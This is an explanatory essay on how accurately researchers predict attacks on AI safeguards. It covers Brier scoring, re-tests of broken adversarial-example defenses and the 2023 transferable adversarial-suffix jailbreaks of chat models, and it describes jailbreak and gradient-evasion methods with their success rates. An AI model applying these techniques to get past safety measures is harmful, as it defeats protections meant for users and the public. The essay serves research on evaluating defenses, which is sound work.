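# How well safety researchers predict which attacks on AI safeguards will succeed

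## Safeguards, attacks and how a prediction is scored

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI model from giving harmful output, such as help with building a weapon. Developers add safeguards to the models they release, and researchers inside and outside the companies attack them to find weaknesses. This is called red-teaming when the owner consents. The people who build and test safeguards act on their expectations about which attacks will succeed. For example, a company that trusts its safeguards has less reason to delay a release or pay for more testing.

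Some expectations have been far off. The developers of MetaSecAlign, a method of training language models to ignore commands planted in the material they read, reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used a stronger attack on it in the same setting and succeeded 96% of the time. For most of the twelve defenses they tested, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

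The 2% was not clearly a bad prediction. It came from a fixed set of known attacks and may describe that set accurately. It becomes a prediction only when someone assumes it holds for attacks outside the set. So before judging how well researchers predict, we need to know what kind of safeguard they had in mind, what the attacker had to work with, and exactly what the researchers expected to happen.

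### The main kinds of safeguard

A language model produces text using its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Safety training adjusts those weights so that the model refuses harmful requests. Developers often include known attacks among the training examples, hoping the model will learn to resist unknown ones too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this "a standard but flawed defense".

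Classifiers are separate models that monitor the main one. An input classifier reads the user's request, an output classifier reads the answer, and either can block the exchange. Some classifiers read the main model's internal signals instead of its text. A developer can add a classifier without retraining anything else, but has to decide how strict to make it, since a stricter one also blocks more harmless requests.

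Developers increasingly combine these layers, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls defence-in-depth. If the layers fail independently, and the classifier misses one attack in ten and the model complies with one in ten, only one in a hundred should pass both. But an attacker will look for inputs that beat both at once, so the failures may not be independent. Nasr and colleagues combined several classifiers and still got attacks past them.

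Resistance to fine-tuning is a harder goal. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, and it can remove a model's refusals as well as teach them. Some researchers try to make safety training survive later fine-tuning. Others leave hazardous material out of the original training, so that there is less to recover. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, cited early evidence in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that this second approach can work, but said it was unclear how well it would work in practice.

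### What the attacker has

An attacker who has a model's weights can run it in private, switch off any separate classifier, and calculate how each small change to the input would shift the output. Anyone can do this with open-weight models, which their developers publish for download, and the developer cannot patch copies that others already have. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK institute's testing, Davies (2025) said open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

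Attackers of closed models can usually only send queries. Sometimes they see the model's numerical scores for its possible outputs, and sometimes only the finished text. Attackers can use the scores to tell whether a failed attempt came close.

A fine-tuning service gives customers an intermediate level of access. They never see the weights but can change them by uploading training examples. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, a list of products the company is withdrawing, shows that self-serve fine-tuning closed to new users in May 2026 and that existing customers can start no new jobs from 6 January 2027. A forecast about this kind of attack on OpenAI's models therefore applies only for a limited time.

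An attacker's knowledge matters as much as their access. Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask anyone proposing a defense to state a threat model, meaning the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defense it faces. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, add that the attacker moves after the defender has fixed every detail, and gets another turn if the defender then changes something. An attacker with no access to the target can also build an attack on a different model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it succeeds on a model it wasn't built against.

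### What the usual figures measure

Much of this vocabulary comes from work on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong, such as a photograph with a few pixel values changed. Researchers measure a classifier's resistance to these changes by its robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still labels correctly when an attacker can alter each one within a set limit.

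The typical attack on a language model is a jailbreak, an input that makes the model answer a request its safeguards should block. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which the attack produces the forbidden output.

An attack's success rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is counted per attempt or per request. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about half when they have ten attempts. If each attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, about 7% of attempts would succeed, and an attacker with fifty attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures, but forecasts of 7% and 50% may still describe the same safeguard.

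Robust accuracy can mislead in a similar way. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on half of the test images, but on different halves. Robust accuracy is 50% against either attack alone, but zero against an attacker who picks the better attack for each image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting accuracy against the best attack for each image.

Grading mistakes aside, all these figures can make a defence look stronger than it is, because they reflect only the best attack anyone tried. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a measured attack success rate is a lower bound on what a better attacker would achieve.

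### Four predictions that are easy to confuse

"Attackers will break this safeguard" can mean at least four things, and a researcher can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

A prediction can be a claim that a successful attack exists. For deployed language models, this claim has been very likely to be right. The UK AI Security Institute reported finding a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across most harmful requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold. Testing can refute the opposite claim, that no attack exists, but can never confirm it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five domains. In July 2026 the researchers ran 1,000 randomly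 assembled jailbreaks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models, and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They did not test attacks that adjust to the target's replies. FAR.AI wrote in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, that the result is "not a certificate of safety".

A prediction about method is more demanding because it names the attack that will work. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defenses for image classifiers, even though the defenses' creators had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, so someone could have correctly predicted that every defense would fail and still been wrong to expect one favourite technique to break them all. Similarly, a defender may correctly expect a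 particular attack to fail but wrongly conclude that the defense is sound.

Forecasters can also predict how much effort an attack will take, which is often the main disagreement about deployed systems. The UK institute compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one of them, and more than 7 hours on the other. Both could be jailbroken, so a forecast of whether a jailbreak existed would not have distinguished them. Timm and colleagues measured effort in money, and estimated that random search would find a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models that resisted the attack, FAR.AI put the cost above $14,000, if such a jailbreak exists. The Singapore Consensus says that attackers consistently get past safeguards and that developers have greatly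 raised the effort it takes, and these two claims are compatible.

The last prediction is how much harm a successful attack lets someone do. A model may comply and still give an answer that is wrong, or useless to a novice. Nikolić and colleagues tested this in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) by disguising tasks with checkable answers as harmful requests and comparing the jailbroken model's answers with its ordinary ones. Some jailbreaks made the answers much worse, while the best made them hardly any worse.

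In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a study from Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the performance a model loses to complicated attacks shrinks as models improve. Across 28 jailbreaks, the small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, and the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. They advise against relying on this loss in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Their benchmarks were multiple-choice science questions, however, and in preliminary experiments on a task with several steps the average loss was 40%. The amount of harm a jailbreak unlocks is still the hardest of the four to forecast, partly because no one can measure it directly.

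### How to tell what researchers believed

The best evidence of what a researcher believed is a probability they recorded before the result was known, because it is dated and they cannot quietly revise it. The prediction also needs a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance that decides whether the predicted event happened. Without one, a question like "Will anyone jailbreak this model by June?" is nearly useless. The sensible probability could be 99% if a single forbidden answer counts as a jailbreak, and 30% if only a method that clears the 75% threshold counts.

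A robustness figure in a paper comes next. It also has a date and a number, and its authors have staked some reputation on it. By the standard of Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, a strong defense must hold against future attacks within its threat model as well as existing ones, so publishing a low attack success rate for a defense suggests that a paper's authors expected the rate to stay low. Readers can only guess how low, because an author who reports 2% may privately expect a determined attacker to succeed 5% or 60% of the time.

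A launch statement is weaker evidence because it is written with customers and regulators in mind. A phrase like "our most robust model yet" can be true of a model that attackers break within an hour. Careful companies add that no safeguard is perfect, which is honest but makes the statement compatible with almost any outcome, so it can't be scored as a prediction.

Surprise recalled afterwards is the weakest evidence of what researchers expected. Once people know a result, they tend to remember their expectations as closer to it than they were. Researchers who were astonished by a result may also be more likely to mention it than those who expected it, so a collection of such accounts can make researchers as a whole look more surprised than they were.

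### Scoring a forecast

Once a forecast is a number, scoring it is easy. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, faced the problem at the US Weather Bureau, where he worried that forecasters would learn to play the scoring system instead of saying what they thought. The measure now called the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

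Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means every forecast was completely certain and wrong. Brier's original version counts the error on both outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2.

Suppose a researcher gives each of ten defenses a 10% chance of being broken, and attackers break nine. The penalty is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 for each broken defense and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 for the survivor. The researcher's score is the average penalty, 0.73. A colleague who gave each defense a 90% chance would get penalties of 0.01 nine times and 0.81 once, for a better score of 0.09.

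| Forecast for the ten defenses | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 10% for each | 0.73 |
| 50% for each | 0.25 |
| 90% for each | 0.09 |
| 100% for each | 0.10 |
| 5% for the nine that fell, 1% for the survivor | 0.81 |

Attacks broke nine of the ten safeguards, so predicting a 90% chance of success for every attack scores slightly better than predicting 100%. Brier showed that a forecaster who gives the same probability every time scores best when it equals the actual frequency. Moving from 90% toward either 100% or 50% makes the score worse.

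Forecasters are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 90% of the events they give a 90% chance actually happen. The colleague who said 90% is perfectly calibrated on these ten cases, but ten cases are too few to show that 90% was the right probability. If every defense really had a 70% chance of being broken, independently of the others, nine or more would still be broken about 15% of the time. If the chance were 10%, as the researcher said, the probability of nine or more being broken would be roughly one in a hundred million. A small sample can therefore expose gross overconfidence, but distinguishing a good forecaster from a decent one takes a much larger sample. Small samples are less reliable even for exposing overconfidence when a single new technique breaks many defenses at once, because ten related outcomes provide less evidence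 than ten independent ones.

The forecaster in the last row of the table gave higher probabilities to the nine defenses that fell than to the one that survived. That ranking was perfect, but the score was still the worst of the five. The ability to rank outcomes this way is called discrimination. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of weather scientists, defines it as giving an event a higher forecast probability on the occasions when it occurs, and treats it separately from reliability, the meteorologists' word for calibration. The colleague who said 90% for everything has no discrimination and would be no help in deciding which defense to fix first.

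Brier's data show a mixture of the two. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained more often when the stated probability was higher, but only about half the time when it was 80% or more. The probabilities were in the right order but too high, which a forecaster can correct by adjusting the scale.

The FAR.AI tests showed a similar pattern. Random search and expert guidance ranked the weak points almost identically across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would be a perfect match). But 6.3% of the jailbreaks found by random search were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. Someone who used the cheaper random search to forecast the expert-guided results would have identified the weak points but underestimated the share of universal jailbreaks by a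 factor of 12 for Grok and about 25 for Gemini.

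## Image classifiers: adversarial examples and the defenses that failed

Work on image classifiers provides the longest record of what researchers expected attacks to achieve. Starting in 2013, researchers discovered adversarial examples, published many defenses against them, and attacked each other's defenses under rules clear enough to show whose expectations were right.

### The discovery

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues were studying what deep neural networks learn from images. They took pictures that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a different label. *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), says the team expected the search to alter the background or the shape of the object, but the changes were almost invisible.

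In their paper, they explained that this was unexpected because a network that recognises objects well should withstand small changes to its input, since a small change cannot turn one kind of object into another. They wrote this after they knew the result, so it is weak evidence of what they would have predicted. But it identifies the failed assumption that good performance on ordinary images implies stable performance on nearly identical images.

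Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), a set of slides from a November 2014 discussion among statisticians at Carnegie Mellon, compares the two on handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with a typical size of 0.063, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a typical size of 0.1 left it at 51%. David Choi, a member of the group, guessed that the weakness might be a general feature of inputs with very many dimensions, since most points would then lie close to some boundary between labels. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) examines the question theoretically for convolutional networks, a common design for image classifiers.

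Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that much simpler classifiers have the same problem, because many small changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose a classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses a label according to whether the total is above zero. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. If every weight has size w, an attacker who nudges each input by ε in the harmful direction moves the total by 3,072 × ε × w, because every nudge pushes the total the same way. Random nudges of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move it by only about 55 × ε × w, where 55 is roughly the square root of 3,072.

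People's surprise at adversarial examples depended on what they were used to. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow recalled that almost any input had until recently been able to fool an object recognition model, and that researchers were "more surprised when object recognition worked than when it didn't".

People who worked on spam filters had even less reason to be surprised, because spammers had been fooling classifiers for years by adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled this as a game in which the spammer receives a penalty for each change to a message and a reward if the message gets through. The spammer's best strategy is to find the changes with the lowest total penalty that fool the filter, and make them only if the reward exceeds the penalty.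 Szegedy's search for the smallest change that flips a label is much the same problem.

Security researchers made bad predictions too. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to evade it. Their most aggressive attack worked on only 0.025% of malicious files when the classifier was nonlinear (its score was more complicated than a weighted sum). They said they had no rigorous explanation, but suspected that attackers would find the nonlinear transformation too hard to reverse. Biggio and Roli point out that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple to fool nonlinear ones.

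*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) refuted the conjecture within the year. It used an attack designed for nonlinear classifiers to get malicious PDFs past them. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker had no access to the detector's internals and had to build a substitute from 100 sample files. Šrndić and Laskov, who had proposed the conjecture, co-wrote the paper.

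### How an attack uses the gradient, and how a defense can hide it

Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defenses, said in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Developers train a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. To do this, they compute the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. An attacker can instead compute the slope with respect to each pixel, then adjust the pixels to increase the loss.

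The standard version, projected gradient descent, repeats one step many times:

xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

Here xₖ is the image after k steps, y is the correct label, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and α is the step size. "Sign" keeps only whether each gradient value is positive or negative, so every pixel value moves by the same amount. If a pixel value has moved beyond the limit, "Proj" brings it back within it. For CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour images in ten categories, the usual limit is 8/255, or 8 levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

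The attack follows the slope of the loss, so it fails if the loss is flat around an image, jagged, or different each time the attacker computes it. A defense that makes the loss behave this way may leave just as many adversarial examples nearby and only make them harder to find with this method.

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues found that neural networks seemed to resist their PDF attack much better than other classifiers did. They traced this to large flat regions where the gradient was close to zero, which stopped the attack's search almost at once. When they added a term that pulled the search toward files resembling legitimate ones, it no longer stalled, and the attack worked much better.

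Athalye, Carlini and Wagner gave the problem its fullest treatment in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, where they described three ways a defense can hide the gradient and a countermeasure for each:

- Some defenses process the image in a way that has no usable slope, such as rounding pixel values. The attacker runs the real defense to get its answer, but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
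- Some make random changes to the image or the network. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Some run the image through such a long chain of computation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. The attacker rewrites the problem in different variables, so that the search no longer has to go through the chain.

They also listed symptoms that reveal a hidden gradient before anyone has designed a better attack. One symptom is an attack with full access to the model doing worse than an attack without access, since an attacker with full access can do anything the other attacker can. The developers of thermometer encoding, for example, reported that their defense had 80% robust accuracy against their own full-access attack. But in the same tests, adversarial examples made for a different model reduced accuracy to 67%. Anyone who noticed the discrepancy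 could have predicted, without running new experiments, that the 80% figure would fall.

### Re-testing the published defenses

Four studies checked in bulk whether published robustness figures held up against new attacks within the same limits.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting and rejecting adversarial examples. They avoided hand-picking weak targets by taking the methods from the first seven papers to propose such detectors. They tested each detector against an attacker who did not know it was there and, where necessary, against one who knew everything about it and one who knew only how its developers had built it.

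Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than researchers had believed, even against an attacker unaware of them. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector added an extra label, "adversarial", to the classifier's ten digits. It caught 98.5% of the unaware attacker's images, but the informed attacker succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

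Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked all nine defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed, without a mathematical proof, to resist an attacker with full access. Seven of the nine hid the gradient. The attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially.

Accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 30% for thermometer encoding combined with training on adversarial examples, which was worse than the same kind of training without the encoding. It fell from 46% to 9% for PixelDefend, which tries to clean up an image before classifying it. Xie and colleagues made a prediction that was unusually explicit for this literature and unusually quickly refuted. They had proposed resizing and padding each image at random, and reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. They dismissed an attack that covered a larger range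 of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner carried out that attack, and accuracy fell to zero.

Developers' inexperience in testing against adaptive attacks does not seem to have been the main reason these defenses failed. By Tramèr and colleagues' count, developers had tested almost no defenses with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018, and nearly all by 2020. If inexperience had been the main problem, the newer defenses should have held up better than they did.

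The attacks broke all thirteen defenses examined, and most of the defenses turned out to add no robustness. The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Many developers had tested their defense with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it to their own. Others had set the attack to maximise the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search could have missed the adversarial examples. The developers of twelve defenses agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

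By then, a crude forecast from past results would have done well. The two earlier studies had defeated 17 of 19 defenses. Giving each of the thirteen an 89% chance of failing on that basis would have produced a Brier score of about 0.01, compared with 0.81 for a forecaster who trusted the developers and said 10%. Re-testers may prefer defenses they expect to break, which would inflate the failure rate. This is less of a concern here because the two earlier teams chose their targets by a fixed rule, and Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs for variety and reported every result.

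### How large the errors were

These three studies depended on experts designing attacks for particular defenses. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, an automatic test that anyone can run with the same settings on any model. It combines four attacks and counts the defense as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their step size automatically, one looks for the smallest change to the image that changes its label, and one searches at random without using the gradient.

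Using four different attacks guards against being misled by hidden gradients. The developers of one model in the study included a component designed to destroy gradient information, and reported 52.4% robust accuracy. The attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the model failed on every image. Random search, which doesn't use gradients, cut accuracy to 20.44%, and the four attacks together cut it to 18.5%.

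Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models and, for all but one, measured a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. They also ran nine tests on randomized defenses. Every result was lower than the reported figure, and seven were lower by more than 10 points.

The table below gives eight of their 25 results for CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8/255. Carmon, Rice, Qin, Madry and Mustafa each developed one of the models with colleagues. The other three came from the pairs Zhang and Xu, Wang and Zhang, and Kim and Wang.

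| Developers | Claimed robust accuracy | Measured with AutoAttack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 59.53% | 2.97 |
| Rice and colleagues | 58% | 53.42% | 4.58 |
| Qin and colleagues | 52.81% | 52.84% | −0.03 |
| Madry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.04% | 3.00 |
| Kim and Wang | 57.23% | 34.22% | 23.01 |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 36.45% | 32.25 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 26.93% | 39.97 |
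| Mustafa and colleagues | 32.32% | 0.28% | 32.04 |

Across all 25 models, the average gap is 11.5 points and the median is only 4. The claim was within 6 points of the measurement for sixteen models and between 11.5 and 40 points too high for the other nine. Most developers were therefore slightly optimistic, and a large minority were far too optimistic. A small gap is hardly a failing, because any stronger attack will lower the measured figure a little. Some developers also used only part of the test set, which adds some noise.

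The claims were also a poor guide to which models were best. Among the 25, the rank correlation between claimed and measured accuracy was 0.38. Four of the five highest claims were too high by 24 points or more, so a reader choosing a defense in 2020 by its published number would probably have chosen a broken one. Seven models reported higher accuracy than the one from Madry and colleagues but had lower measured accuracy. One would expect this pattern if unusually high claims sometimes come from strong defenses and sometimes from weak tests.

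AutoAttack may also overestimate a defense's robustness. Croce and Hein present it as the minimum test that any new defense should pass, and an attack designed for a particular defense can still succeed more often.

### Adversarial training and certified defenses

The model from Madry and colleagues held up because of how they trained it. Adversarial training means attacking the network during training and teaching it the correct labels for the altered images. In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

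E[ max L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where the maximum is over every change δ within the limit, and E is the average over training images x with labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so developers use projected gradient descent to approximate it.

In their 2018 re-test, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not reduce the accuracy that Madry and colleagues had claimed for their defense, and found none of the signs of a hidden gradient. Two years later, AutoAttack lowered that accuracy by three percentage points. The other defense to survive the re-test was a variant of adversarial training. Its developers had claimed about 16% accuracy, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner measured 15%. They attributed the low claim to the developers having already tested the defense with a strong attack.

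Claiming only modest robustness did not guarantee that the claim would hold, as the 32.32% from Mustafa and colleagues shows. The strength of the attack that developers used to test their own model seems to have mattered more. Attack strength also matters during training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defenses combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, and noted that a network trained against a weak attack will not resist a stronger one.

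Adversarial training provides limited protection even where it works. The CIFAR-10 model from Madry and colleagues correctly labels 87% of unaltered images, compared with about 95% for a good ordinary classifier, and it mislabels about half of those when they are attacked. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the method as still robust in practice, but says that it scales poorly to large models and does not protect against kinds of change that the developer did not train for.

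Certified defenses rely on proofs rather than tests against known attacks. In one approach, the developer calculates bounds on the network's scores that hold for every permitted change to an image. If the bounds show that the correct label always scores highest, no attack limited to those changes can succeed on that image, including attacks that nobody has thought of. The share of test images that pass this check is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

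A proof gives a lower bound on a model's robust accuracy and an attack gives an upper bound, so using both narrows the range in which the true figure can lie. For one certified model in Croce and Hein's study, which classifies handwritten digits, the proven lower bound was 93.32% and AutoAttack measured 93.96%. The true value therefore lies within a range of 0.64 points, and the 96.38% that the model's developers had reported was too high.

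The proof covers only the changes that the developer specified, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who rotates the image or exceeds the limit. In 2020 certified models also did worse than adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10 when the permitted changes were large, but they later improved. In his 2022 slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini named certified robustness on ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, as the result that had surprised him most. He seems to have underestimated this defense, after years of showing that other people were too optimistic about defenses.

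### Progress on CIFAR-10 since 2020

The most robust model in Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results kept 59.53% accuracy under attack at the usual limit on perturbation size. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk given about four years later, Carlini recalled that the trend up to 2020 had made him "pretty optimistic". Progress had looked roughly linear, and at that rate accuracy would have reached something like 90% by the time of the talk, but it had levelled off. Carlini was recalling his expectation, not citing a recorded forecast, though people have less reason to invent a memory of having been wrong.

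He said that researchers had written more than nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem. In the 2022 slides he compared this with encryption, where researchers took only about six years to arrive at a standard that is "basically perfect". He said researchers in his own field, by contrast, kept publishing defenses that undergraduates could break. But he thought the field had become very good at evaluating defenses, at least when people tried hard.

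Developers did not always try hard to break their own defenses. In the talk, Carlini demonstrated an attack on a defense from that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. When he ran the developers' own attack, the model's accuracy went up, a clear sign that the attack was faulty. He reversed the direction of the search by changing one character of code, and accuracy fell from 92% to 5%.

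Croce and Hein, working on a different team from Carlini and using an automatic test, also found many large failures alongside slow progress by adversarial training. Their results are a useful check on Carlini's because he has made a career of breaking defenses and might be expected to judge them harshly. In 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still found no defense that combined scalability, proven guarantees and practical robustness.

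Carlini was more worried about language models, although he granted that text might be easier to defend because an attacker can choose from fewer inputs. He said he could tell within two days whether a new defense for an image classifier worked, but he did not think anyone could do the same for a language model.

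## Adversarial suffixes that transferred between language models (2023)

Carlini's doubts about testing language models go back at least to a June 2023 experiment. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested two existing automated attacks on Vicuna, an open-weight chat model with safety training. The attacks could add up to 30 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) to the user's side of a conversation. An attack succeeded if the model then produced a chosen toxic phrase.

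The stronger attack, ARCA, succeeded 6% of the time when the added text came before the user's question and 8% when it came after. The other attack, GBDA, succeeded 0% and 1% of the time, respectively. Against GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time.

### Testing the attacks themselves

These results could mean that safety training had made Vicuna robust, or that the attacks were too weak to reveal its flaws. To find out, the team tested the attacks on problems known to have a solution, so that any failure would be due to the attack. They found the solutions by brute force, putting up to a million different strings of tokens in front of a passage of text and recording GPT-2's next word each time. For some passages the next word was nearly always the same, but a very few strings produced a different one. The researchers then tested whether each attack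 could find any string that produced the rare word.

ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA 3.1%. Even when allowed ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. The researchers tested only GPT-2 because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much computation, but they argued that attacks that fail on an easy model are unlikely to succeed on a hard one. The test showed that the low success rates against Vicuna were almost no evidence that it lacked weaknesses, though it did not show that Vicuna had any.

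Better evidence of weaknesses came from chat models that accept images. A standard gradient-based attack on the image made all four models produce toxic text every time. Some of these models converted the image into the same kind of numbers that Vicuna computes from words, then passed those numbers to Vicuna. So some numerical inputs could make Vicuna produce toxic text, but it was not yet known whether any words could do the same.

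Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better automated text attack "may be able to induce harmful output" in a safety-trained model. That wording is hard to refute, but they also wrote more firmly that they expected stronger attacks to succeed. They gave no probability, date or success rate.

### One suffix for many requests and models

A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) published a stronger attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It adds a string of mostly meaningless text, called a suffix, to the end of a forbidden request. An automated search repeatedly changes the suffix to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The search uses the gradient to choose which changes to try, so it needs the model's weights. To find a suffix that works across many requests and models, the researchers ran the search on 25 requests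 at once, and in some cases on several open models.

A suffix built on Vicuna worked on 98% of new requests to Vicuna, and one built on Meta's Llama 2 worked on 84% of new requests to Llama 2. The researchers then tried suffixes built only on open models against five closed ones, using 388 harmful requests.

| Closed model | Request alone | With one suffix | With any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
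| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The last column counts a request as a success if any of the four suffixes worked, so the attacker had more chances. The researchers also sampled eight answers per prompt from PaLM-2, a Google model, and only one from each of the other models, which gave PaLM-2 more chances to produce a forbidden answer.

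The suffixes very rarely worked on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that the lower success rates on newer models were some evidence that attacks would not keep succeeding, but they suspected that the comparison made Claude look more robust than it was. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which may have made it an unusually good stand-in for OpenAI's models, and Claude's chat interface seemed to have a separate input filter. They got past Claude 2 in some cases by adding a manual trick. On GPT-3.5, one author spent up to 30 seconds rewording each failed request, and nearly all of them then succeeded.

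The two papers that reported success rates of 8% and 98% on Vicuna, a month apart, set different tasks, so the new search method does not by itself explain the increase. In June the attack had to produce a particular toxic phrase, while in July any reasonable attempt by the model to carry out the harmful request counted. When Zou and colleagues tested AutoPrompt, a search method from 2020, on the July task with a separate suffix for each request, it reached 95% on Vicuna and the new method reached 99%. The improvement was much clearer on harder tasks. On new requests to Llama 2, a single AutoPrompt suffix succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 84% for the new method.

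A three-year-old method could already break Vicuna once someone gave it a suitable goal. Zou and colleagues guessed that earlier researchers had missed this because they were mostly trying to fool text classifiers. Getting a classifier to relabel a film review by adding gibberish proves little, so those researchers had looked for subtle changes of wording instead.

### What the researchers expected

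The conjecture that stronger attacks would work was correct. It deserves some credit as a forecast because it was published when the measured success rates suggested the opposite, and the reasons given for it turned out to be sound. However, Carlini and Nasr co-wrote both papers, and they may have known in June that a stronger attack was coming.

The June paper's forecast gave no timescale, so the one-month gap doesn't refute it, but a developer who read the paper would not have learned that the problem was urgent. Later attacks with the same method took even less time. In his December 2023 talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zico Kolter, one of the July paper's authors, described an attack on Llama Guard, Meta's model for labeling conversations as safe or unsafe. On the day Meta released it, his team found a string that made it label anything as safe.

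The conjecture also did not mention transfer to other companies' models, and that transfer surprised the July authors. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team had broken Meta's open model and was discussing the result when Zifan Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT. "We didn't set out to attack proprietary large language models and chatbots," said Matt Fredrikson, another author. Kolter said in his talk that it was "not that surprising" for the attack to succeed when the attacker has the model's weights, but he called the rate of transfer "very surprising".

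These are recollections and may be unreliable, but the detail about Wang suggests that the team did not think transfer was likely. A team that did would probably have planned to test for it.

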